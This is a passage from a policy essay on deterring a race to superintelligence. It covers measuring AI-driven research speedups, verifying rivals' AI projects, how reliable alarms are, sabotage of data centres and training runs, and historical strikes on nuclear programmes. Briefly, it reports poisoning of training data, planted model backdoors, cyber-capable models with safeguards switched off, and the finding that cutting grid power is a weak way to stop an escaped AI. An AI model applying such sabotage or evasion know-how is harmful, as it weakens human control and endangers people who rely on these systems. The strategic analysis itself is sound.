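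These figures are uncertain, which matters to anyone who hopes to use them as an alarm. METR's main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3.

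*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance, or look set to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It was less definite in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There it put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

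METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw none of the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

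In this case, the company had invited the inspectors in and set the threshold itself. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside, about a project that might be trying to mislead it.

Cotra also explains why a doubling in the growth rate of a model's capability is a larger change than it sounds. Capability depends on the computing power used to train the model and on improvements in method that get more from each unit of computing power. If the two contributed equally to past growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, improvements in method must come three times as fast for overall growth to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

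Finding those improvements takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no extra computing power, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in results, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. A naive extrapolation, in which faster research produces better AI that speeds up research again, reaches superintelligence within a year.

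That extrapolation could easily fail, since a bottleneck might appear at any stage. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, is a more common name for intelligence recursion.)

These findings make the word "fully" in the proposed red line a serious weakness. A laboratory could keep a few people to approve experiments and get nearly all the speed of a recursion without crossing the line. A red line based on the speed of progress, like Anthropic's, would close that loophole, but rivals would have to agree on a number that METR, with access to the company's own data, could only estimate at between 1.3 and 3.

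### What a satellite can count

Even a clear line is useless to a rival that cannot see who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers gives four reasons to expect poor visibility. The first is that the easiest things to observe, such as chips, data centres and total computing power, are unreliable signs of progress. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones but cost much less to develop, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

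Outsiders can still learn a good deal about the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, used commercial satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the method.

The analysts counted the cooling units on each building, used their type and size to estimate how much heat they could remove, and from that calculated how much electricity the computers inside could use. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The analysts excluded one zone because it has very few cooling towers and so probably holds no powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings have room for an estimated 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades in one image, and what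 looked like water vapour above a cooling tower in another, suggested that buildings were in use.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the three buildings already running hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the high end is far below SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about fourteen times Horinger's estimated capacity. *Huawei Horinger* also projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. A government with better satellites and its own agents could presumably make these estimates more precise.

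A rival can probably rule out a giant, secret data centre of the conventional kind, even if it cannot tell what the chips in a known one are doing. Working out a whole country's computing power is harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from demand for AI services that China has between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on how much of the hardware is idle.

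Some of the computing power available to a country is abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the capacity that China accesses through foreign cloud services at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026. This is more than ten times the capacity of Horinger, and a satellite watching Chinese territory would miss it. The companies that rent out the chips are better placed to notice what their customers are doing, at least if someone requires them to check.

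### What stays inside the laboratory

Models are easier to hide than buildings. Madison Mills of the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

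A rival that judged an American laboratory by its products would underestimate it, even more so if the companies stopped releasing their best models. A company may hold back a model because it is unsafe, but from abroad this looks much like holding it back to gain a secret advantage.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assumed that breakthroughs would stay fairly visible because private companies have strong commercial reasons to publicise them. That assumption looks less safe after Mills's report, though the report itself shows how much information leaks out. Over two dozen people talked to a journalist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which publicly revealed roughly how strong that model was. Anthropic's warning about accelerated progress appeared in a document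 for investors. An attentive Chinese analyst could have followed all of this without using spies.

Arnold is also concerned about speed. Rivals can act only between the first visible sign of a recursion and its completion, and a breakthrough could make that period too short to use. METR's assessment, an example of how long a careful judgement takes, required eleven weeks of access and another week before publication. Twelve weeks would leave rivals time to act if a recursion lasted two years, but if it lasted three months, the finding would arrive as the recursion ended. A government could act on rougher evidence, but it would then be wrong more often.

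Sarah Kreps, in the opening paper of the same collection, also sees danger in a slow race. If nobody knows for a long time how far anyone has got, states have many chances to misjudge one another, so Kreps suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. The argument depends on the transparency, because speed alone would shorten the period of confusion but also leave rivals less time to correct a mistake.

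### Many laboratories, and spies who may be thieves

A government also has to watch many places at once. By Arnold's count, at least a dozen laboratories in the United States were developing frontier models in 2025, some across several sites, with more in allied countries. A bid could begin at any of them, and each is another source of misleading signs.

Arnold thinks that China could recognise an American bid more easily than the United States could recognise a Chinese one. Security at American laboratories was poor, and an open society gives foreign agents more freedom to operate. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate because they work closely with a government that can monitor its citizens with few restrictions, although many of them publish their models' weights. This asymmetry is somewhat reassuring, since most writers worry about an American bid that China would need to detect.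 It would matter more if China took the lead, or if American companies improved their security.

The last problem Arnold raises is that spying on a rival's project may itself cause trouble. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. The laboratory's government cannot tell whether the spy came to check on the project or to copy it, and has good reason to assume the worst. During the Cold War the two superpowers tacitly tolerated some spying, but some botched missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation. A state that fears sabotage also has a motive to spread false information that makes its progress look slower than it is. A rival that discovers this will trust reassuring evidence less in future, even when it is true.

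Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. This is true, since a frightened government might attack a data centre even without a policy of deterrence. But a country that relies on the threat of sabotage still needs to know when a rival has done something that should trigger it. Missing such an act, or responding to one that never happened, would defeat the purpose of the threat.

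### One machine for many purposes

Arms control works best when weapons look different from civilian goods, or when an inspector can examine them without learning much else. AI has neither advantage, which is why Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same software can route parcels or plan the movements of a drone swarm, and an army can quickly convert it to military use because little of the hardware has to change. During the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants soon turned commercial drones into weapons.

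Inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn about nuclear material but almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft, because the nuclear industry is narrow and largely separate from others. Inspectors checking the purpose of an AI model, by contrast, might need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses. That could expose military weaknesses and valuable trade secrets, so a government with nothing to hide about recursion may still refuse inspection.

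Vaynman and Volpe would ask leading states and companies to make military AI recognisable rather than try to control AI as such. For example, they could require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry technical marks that civilian systems lack. This might help keep AI out of certain weapons, but it would do less to reveal a recursion, which can take place in a commercial company, without military involvement, on the machines that serve its customers.

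### Checking what the chips are doing

A negotiated system of checks could reveal more than satellites and spies can. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a demanding example for the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on chips covered by the agreement. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A joint office would compare these records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it would ask for managed access, an inspection that shows inspectors only what they need to see.

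Under a rule like this, a rival only has to judge whether a large undeclared run took place, not whether the project is a bid for dominance. A power-sharing agreement could likewise treat any large undeclared project as a breach, whatever its purpose. But this could miss a recursion, which may consist of thousands of AIs running many small experiments, with no single training run big enough to declare.

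The supporting technology is at an early stage. Location checks are the simplest kind. In a common design, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer returns within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip has left the country where it is supposed to be, but not what it is computing.

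Daley describes hardware that uses cryptography to prove how someone has used it without revealing the details of the training. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called the work on location checks and AI-assisted inspection early but promising. Almost a year later, Daley was still writing for people who were designing such limits rather than running them.

Better instruments alone won't settle whether a rival is bidding for dominance. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how many inspections to allow each year. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later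 that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley expects AI to make this trade-off worse. Inspectors with better AI tools will catch more violations, but they will also deduce more secrets from the same records, so the host will show them less. Daley's scheme also assumes that both sides want early warning. A leader that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to give its rivals that warning, so the state most likely to make a bid is the least likely to accept the checks, unless its rivals can pressure it.

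### How often an alarm would be right

Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. In a false negative, a rival misses a real bid, perhaps because it relied on a new model design that needed no unusual hardware. In a false positive, the rival sees a bid where there is none. For example, Arnold imagines the US government watching China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service and concluding that China is racing ahead.

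False positives could be common. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is making a secret bid for dominance this year. If there is a bid, its intelligence services raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time. If there is none, something innocent sets off an alarm 10 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of alarms would then be false. These assumptions are only illustrative, but few analysts would call them pessimistic about the quality of the intelligence.

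In 1,000 such years there would be 50 real bids, and the services would detect 40 of them. There would also be 950 years without a bid, and 95 of those would produce a false alarm. The chance that an alarm signals a real bid is therefore

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

About seven alarms in ten would be false, even though the services detect four bids in five. The absence of an alarm would be much more reliable, since a bid would be under way in only 10 of the 865 years without one, or a little over 1 per cent. After an alarm, the 30 per cent chance that a bid is under way may justify more spying or an urgent telephone call, but it is weak grounds for a missile strike.

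The result depends on the three assumptions to very different degrees:

| Prior chance of a bid | Real bids detected | False alarms when there is no bid | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 51% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |

Detecting every bid would hardly make the alarms more trustworthy, because innocent events would still cause most of them. Reducing false alarms does far more. Much also depends on the prior, which the government has to base on its general opinion of the rival. Two governments could look at the same satellite image and estimate the probability of a bid at 7 per cent and 67 per cent because one began more suspicious than the other.

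The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of laboratories a government monitors. If it monitors twelve separately, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given year, it will get at least one in about 72 per cent of years in which nobody is making a bid for dominance.

An obvious precaution is to wait for a second source. If two equally good and fully independent sources both raise the alarm, the chance of a real bid rises to 77 per cent, but waiting for both means detecting only 64 per cent of bids. Real sources are also rarely independent. A large purchase of chips might alarm both the satellite analysts and the agents on the ground, and their agreement would then add little to the evidence of a bid.

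Inspection helps more, provided that innocent states accept it. Suppose the government asks to inspect after every alarm, and every state that is making a bid refuses. If half of the innocent states also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, only 46 per cent of refusals come from states making a bid. If a more discreet method of inspection persuades nine in ten innocent states to accept, the figure rises to 81 per cent. For this purpose, a way for states to prove their innocence without revealing secrets is more useful than sharper satellite images. Inspection works only if the inspectors are hard to fool, because a state that was confident of deceiving them would agree to be inspected.

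## What an attack could disable, and for how long

A government that trusts its warning of a rival's project must still be able to stop it. Delaney sets a modest standard for success, a delay of at least six months. Whether an attack would cause that long a delay depends on what the attacker damages and how quickly the leader can replace it.

### Spoiling a training run

The sabotage that is hardest to notice targets the training run. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine insiders tampering with the training data, or hackers gradually degrading the process, so that the finished model performs disappointingly. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which would help hide the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues also think gaining enough access is easy, because a single undiscovered flaw in a phone or an office messaging app would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

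The delay depends on when the developer notices the damage. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so if they catch the damage early, they can go back to the last good copy and lose a few days. If they discover it only when the model is finished, they may have to repeat months of work. They can shorten the delay by testing more often.

Delaney describes a subtler effect of sabotage, which is that the United States could come to distrust its own AI. If China hid a backdoor in an American model, or just claimed that it had, the United States might hesitate to use its AI for weapons or intelligence work. This matters because a decisive advantage would come from military use. A false claim takes almost no effort to make, although the United States could respond by training a new model under tighter security.

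### A few giant sites, or hundreds of targets

Physical attacks are cruder, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one is hardly practical. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and would raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Burial would also not protect the site against hackers or disloyal staff.

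Mazarr thinks the threat of physical attack fails because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Both positions can be true because they concern different targets. Mazarr counts a country's whole AI industry, whereas an attacker who wants to stop one training run may need to hit only the few sites large enough for it. Much of the computing power is concentrated in very large sites such as Colossus 2. The attacker's task gets harder if the leader can move the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney expect that the leader could shift training to another site, rebuild the one it lost, or spread the work over many smaller sites.

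Spreading the work across distant sites slows it down, because the machines have to exchange results constantly over long connections. But it is already feasible, as Google showed in 2023 when it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. An intelligence recursion may be easier to disperse than a single large training run, since thousands of AIs running separate small experiments don't all have to be in one place. The largest training runs still seem vulnerable to severe disruption, but will become less so if developers disperse their computers for commercial reasons or because they fear an attack.

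Delaney mentions one weapon that would overcome dispersal, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. These could damage electronics and power grids across the continental United States and might set AI back by years. They would also wreck much of the civilian economy, so an attacker could hardly present them as a limited measure against an AI project.

### How fast computing power comes back

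Even a very destructive attack on data centres may not cause a long delay if the chip factories keep working. Suppose that the leader's stock of AI chips has been doubling every year, and that an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If deliveries continue on schedule, the stock after t years, as a multiple of what it was just before the attack, is

2^t − f

The leader is back to where it started when this equals 1, which happens after log₂(1 + f) years.

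| Share of chips destroyed | Time to regain the old level | Lag behind the old trend two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 7 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 4 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 5 months |

Destroying every chip in the country would set the leader back one year. This assumes that the stock of chips doubles annually, so the next year's deliveries would equal the number destroyed.

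The assumption that deliveries continue uninterrupted favors the leader, because new chips need buildings and electricity, which take time to provide, and the attacker could strike again. But the leader does not have to spread the loss equally among its projects. If its most important project used a third of the country's chips and half of the country's chips survived, the government could keep that project at full strength by reassigning chips from consumer services.

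By the same arithmetic, the supply of chips seems a better target than the chips themselves, because a leader that loses half its stock and receives no replacements stays at half. Most of the best hardware comes from Taiwan, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could cut off the supply. But a blockade would hardly slow a project that already has enough chips to begin a recursion. It would also hurt every other country that buys from the same factories, possibly including the attacker.

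Cutting off electricity looks like an easier way to stop a large site. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers whether American officials could stop an AI that had escaped its operator's control this way, and concludes that disconnecting it from the grid would be a weak last resort. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper covers lawful domestic shutdowns, whereas an enemy could also attack the generators. But if an attacker damages only the grid, the project may continue.

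### What survives the loss of a building

The weights of a finished model are a file that a developer can store in several places. As Colgan and colleagues point out, running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained it. An attacker may be able to stop the model from existing by hitting a handful of buildings before training ends, but afterwards it would have to find every copy.

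Destroying computers would still slow a recursion that had already begun, because the AIs need computers to run on and to carry out their experiments. But the leader would keep the progress it had already made, and its researchers would still know how they had made it, so a second attempt would probably go faster than the first.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The Iran war of 2026 is the best evidence so far of what physical attacks do to large commercial data centres. In early March, Iranian drones hit several sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to the company's account, quoted by Haranas in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), the strikes weakened buildings and interrupted the power supply, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some places. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said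 they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. In July they claimed another successful attack, with cruise missiles, on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

Six months after the drone strikes, Amazon said it could not restart several of the sites, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026). The whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. In the Emirates, Amazon could not recover the data in one of its three zones, which are separate groups of data centres meant to keep a local failure from spreading. Some customers lost their data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

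The attack is strong evidence that a few drones can disable a modern data centre. Judged by the buildings alone, it would meet Delaney's six-month standard. But most of the work done in them stopped for a much shorter time. Amazon said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Haranas adds that the company planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, so the lost sites were a small part of its business.

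An AI developer could not move as easily as most of Amazon's customers. A bank that loses a data centre needs somewhere to restore its records, but a frontier laboratory needs an enormous number of spare advanced chips. Advanced chips are scarce, and their owners would not give them up without a government order or a very high price. The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iranian drones, whereas China would have to strike across the Pacific to hit a data centre in Tennessee. That distance makes Mazarr's doubts about a purely conventional attack more plausible.

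### Earlier attacks on weapons programmes

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes several times, and historians still disagree about how long the attacks delayed them. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Supporters of the raid say that without it, Saddam Hussein might have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

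The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, which it had not had before, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. By Dan Reiter's account, the programme grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to about 7,000. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to a bomb, and it took the Gulf War and the inspections that followed to stop it. The dispute over the raid's effects is mostly about what Iraq would have done without it. French technicians and international inspectors were watching the reactor, so Iraq would have found it hard to divert plutonium secretly.

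Israel's second raid looks more successful. On 6 September 2007 it destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert, with North Korean help according to American intelligence. Syria levelled the site, denied that it had been a reactor, and as far as anyone knows never built another. Civil war broke out less than four years later, so no one can say how long the raid alone would have delayed Syria.

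The best-known case of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a malicious program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant break down while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines in late 2009 and early 2010. The journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, who studied international inspectors' figures, concluded that the 2009 version was not very effective and may have benefited Iran on balance. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing in those years.

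Israel openly attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and after the strikes inspectors could not say where it was. Like a model's weights, the stockpile took years of work to produce, and its owner could move it before an attack.

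Fordow is also a useful test of hardening. Iran had built the plant so deep inside a mountain that only the United States had conventional bombs heavy enough to threaten it.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes. Neither government was willing to rely on whatever delay those strikes had achieved. The further delay from the second round is even harder to estimate, because inspectors had already lost track of the uranium.

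These are only a few cases, and each has its own explanation, but the delays seem to depend on how easily the target could be replaced. Iraq and Syria each lost a single large reactor that they could not have built without foreign help, and neither rebuilt it. Iran lost centrifuges, which it could make by the thousand, and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Data centres are more like the centrifuges, since they consist of many identical machines that a rich country can replace, while the chip factories are more like the reactors because they are harder to replace.

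AI differs from all four cases in a way that favours the attacker, because other states are working on the same technology and a delay of a few months could change who is ahead. By contrast, a nuclear programme delayed by two years produces the same bomb two years later, and its neighbours are usually no closer to having one.

### Whether stronger AI helps the attacker

Advances in AI are making cyberattacks easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. A well-run AI laboratory might be a harder target. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened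 targets. Covert sabotage also requires staying hidden, and the model was hardly better at this than an earlier OpenAI model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives their average scores for evasion as 52 and 51 per cent respectively.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks attackers have the advantage for now. Its technology chief for architecture, Dave Chismon, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an AI try thousands of things and needs only one to work, while a defender who lets an AI change a running system may break it.

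The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, also sees a benefit to defenders. AI is helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). By late November the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The victims had mostly neglected ordinary precautions, and a laboratory that expected sabotage by a foreign state would have less excuse for neglecting them.

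The leading AI state's laboratories can use their strongest unreleased models to search their own systems for flaws before any rival has a model that could find them. The average company lacks this advantage, which grows with the state's lead. Cyber sabotage may therefore work best while the race is close and worst after the leader has pulled ahead, which is when a power-sharing agreement would most need a backstop. Better software offers less protection against missiles and disloyal employees, although a superintelligence might find defenses against those as well.

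### What a delay is worth

MIRI points out that Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for airstrikes on data centres assumed that a successful attack would prevent the development of AI smarter than humans. Most of the evidence suggests that an attack would only delay a determined and wealthy state by months, or perhaps a year or two, so the attacker would have to decide whether that delay is enough.

A delay of months may be enough if the race is close. If China is six months behind and an attack costs the United States seven months, China takes the lead, but the United States then has the same reason to sabotage China's project that China had to sabotage America's. If the attack costs the United States only three months, it is still ahead and has a strong reason to disperse and hide what remains of its project. Delaney adds that even an attack that did little damage might let China catch up if the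 United States then slowed down to protect its sites.

Holding a project back for years would take repeated attacks. If each attack delayed the leader by seven months, a rival would need five to gain about three years. Even if each attack had an 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about one time in three. The odds would probably be lower, because the leader would learn from every attack. The attacker would learn too, but it would have to find the leader's new sites before it could apply those lessons.

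In the ten-year example of a broken promise, the leader gains 450 units by refusing to share. Suppose that refusal brings an attack certain to stop all production for a time, after which the leader resumes production and still shares nothing. The leader would lose 100 units for each year of delay, so the stoppage would have to last more than four and a half years to make keeping the promise the better choice. None of the attacks on Iran is likely to have caused a delay even half that long. A rival that can cause only a short delay would have to strike repeatedly, use the time to restore the balance of power, or threaten the leader with some further loss.

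## Whether the threat would be believed and would deter

The threat of sabotage can deter a government from starting a project even if the sabotage would only delay it, provided the government expects the attack and would rather hold back than suffer it. A rival that sees what looks like a bid for dominance must decide whether to carry out a threat that could start a war. Most critics of MAIM doubt either that the government would hold back or that the rival would carry out its threat, and a simple model helps show which of these decisions each objection concerns.

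### Two decisions, in numbers

Let p be the chance that rivals disable the leader's project, which here has to mean a delay long enough to cost it the lead. V is the value of winning, C is the added cost of being disabled, beyond losing the prize, and R is the value of restraint. The leader bids if

(1 − p)V − pC > R

Suppose that V is 100 and R is 20. If an attack costs the leader nothing beyond the project, so that C is 0, the threat deters only if p is above 0.8. If C is 60, p has to be above only 0.5. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure what superintelligence is worth to a government. But the condition can be rearranged in a way that holds whatever the numbers are. The threat deters the leader when

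p > 1 − (R + C)/(V + C)

R + C is how much better off the leader is if it holds back than if it tries and fails. The larger R + C is, the less reliable the threat needs to be.

For the rival, let b be its belief that the bid is real, s the chance that an attack succeeds, D the harm that a successful attack averts, and K the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The rival strikes if

b · s · D > K

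With s at 0.6, D at 100 and K at 30, it strikes when b is above 0.5. A single alarm like the one in the earlier example would not trigger a strike, because it leaves only a 30 per cent chance of a real bid.

If the rival waits for a second independent source before attacking, it is less likely to sabotage an innocent project, but a bid also becomes a better gamble for the leader. In the earlier example, waiting meant catching only 64 per cent of bids. Since the attack then works six times in ten, a leader that makes a bid has a 38 per cent chance of losing its project. To deter it, C would have to be more than 108, which is more than the prize is worth.

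### If halting costs as much as sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in March 2025 that even a believable threat might not deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they reason that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts development itself or its rivals sabotage it. In the model this means that R + C is zero, so the leader has nothing to lose by trying and should bid whenever p is below 1.

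This objection is strongest if the red line covers a country's whole AI effort. If a state only has to refrain from an intelligence recursion, it keeps its chips, its companies and most of the income they earn, so it is much better off holding back than being successfully attacked. MIRI prefers a broader red line, at advanced chips, which would require a state to give up more.

The value of restraint also depends on what the rival does in the meantime. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. If China raced ahead while sabotaging the United States, Washington would probably escalate. *Against racing to AGI* also treats a slowdown on both sides as an effect of mutual deterrence. If such a slowdown raised R from 20 to 50, the leader who feared no added loss would hold back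 at a p of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

Deterrence also depends on a government's temperament. MIRI's David Abecassis, although sceptical of MAIM, thinks a cautious government might pass up a gamble that looks good on average if the likely result was losing a huge investment or starting a war. He counts this in MAIM's favour. But he can also imagine fear or ambition leading a government to accept risks it would normally refuse. And because private companies do most AI development, a government may see leaving them alone as the safe course and worry that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

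Abecassis draws some evidence of how people behave in this position from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, but both sides continued, more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development altogether. The sample is small, as he acknowledges, and players do not suffer the consequences of the wars they start. Still, the result is close to what Rehman and colleagues would predict.

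Hendrycks and Khoja reply that graduated pressure still helps, because the steps a determined state takes to protect its project also slow the project and make it easier to detect. They would also tie the threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that a state weighing its options has a reason to choose slower methods.

In the model, a slower bid produces a smaller lead, which reduces V. If V falls from 100 to 70 while C is 60, the chance of disablement needed to deter falls from 50 to 38 per cent. Exposure raises b, but protection also reduces s, the rival's chance of success. If hardening cuts s from 0.6 to 0.4, the rival will not strike unless its belief b exceeds 75 per cent, so the state's defiance must reveal a great deal to offset its better defences. The reply also concedes part of the point, since slowing a project achieves less than deterring it.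 Slowing may still be the most realistic aim. *Against racing to AGI* supports deterrence but calls it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently.

### Whether the rival would carry out the threat

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would believe a threat to launch large attacks on a nuclear power. Mazarr repeated in 2026 that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons. In the model, s is too low unless the attacker uses nuclear weapons, which would make K too high.

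The difficulty is clearer if each kind of attack has its own chance of success and cost. The figures below are again invented, with D and V at 100 and R at 20.

| Attack | Chance of success | Cost to the rival | Belief the rival needs before it strikes | Added cost needed to deter the leader, if the attack is certain to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 4 | 20% | 300 |
| Conventional missile strike | 60% | 30 | 50% | 33 |
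| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | 95% | 90 | 95% | None |

Low-level sabotage is the most believable threat in MAIM, but also the least likely to change a leader's mind. The rival would launch a cyberattack on thin evidence, but the prospect of one would do little to deter the leader. High-altitude nuclear explosions would deter any leader that expected them, but few would. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that attacks small enough to hide or deny may also have limited effects. He adds that when an attack has almost no downside, even a tiny chance of success is reason enough to try it.

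Wildeford and Delaney think that the target could deter even a cyberattack. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said that the country might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would presumably carry a greater risk of nuclear retaliation. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Delaney adds that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, do not seem able to carry out a strike that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear while they were in flight. An attack meant for a few buildings could look like the start of a nuclear war, which makes a conventional strike much riskier than its physical damage would suggest.

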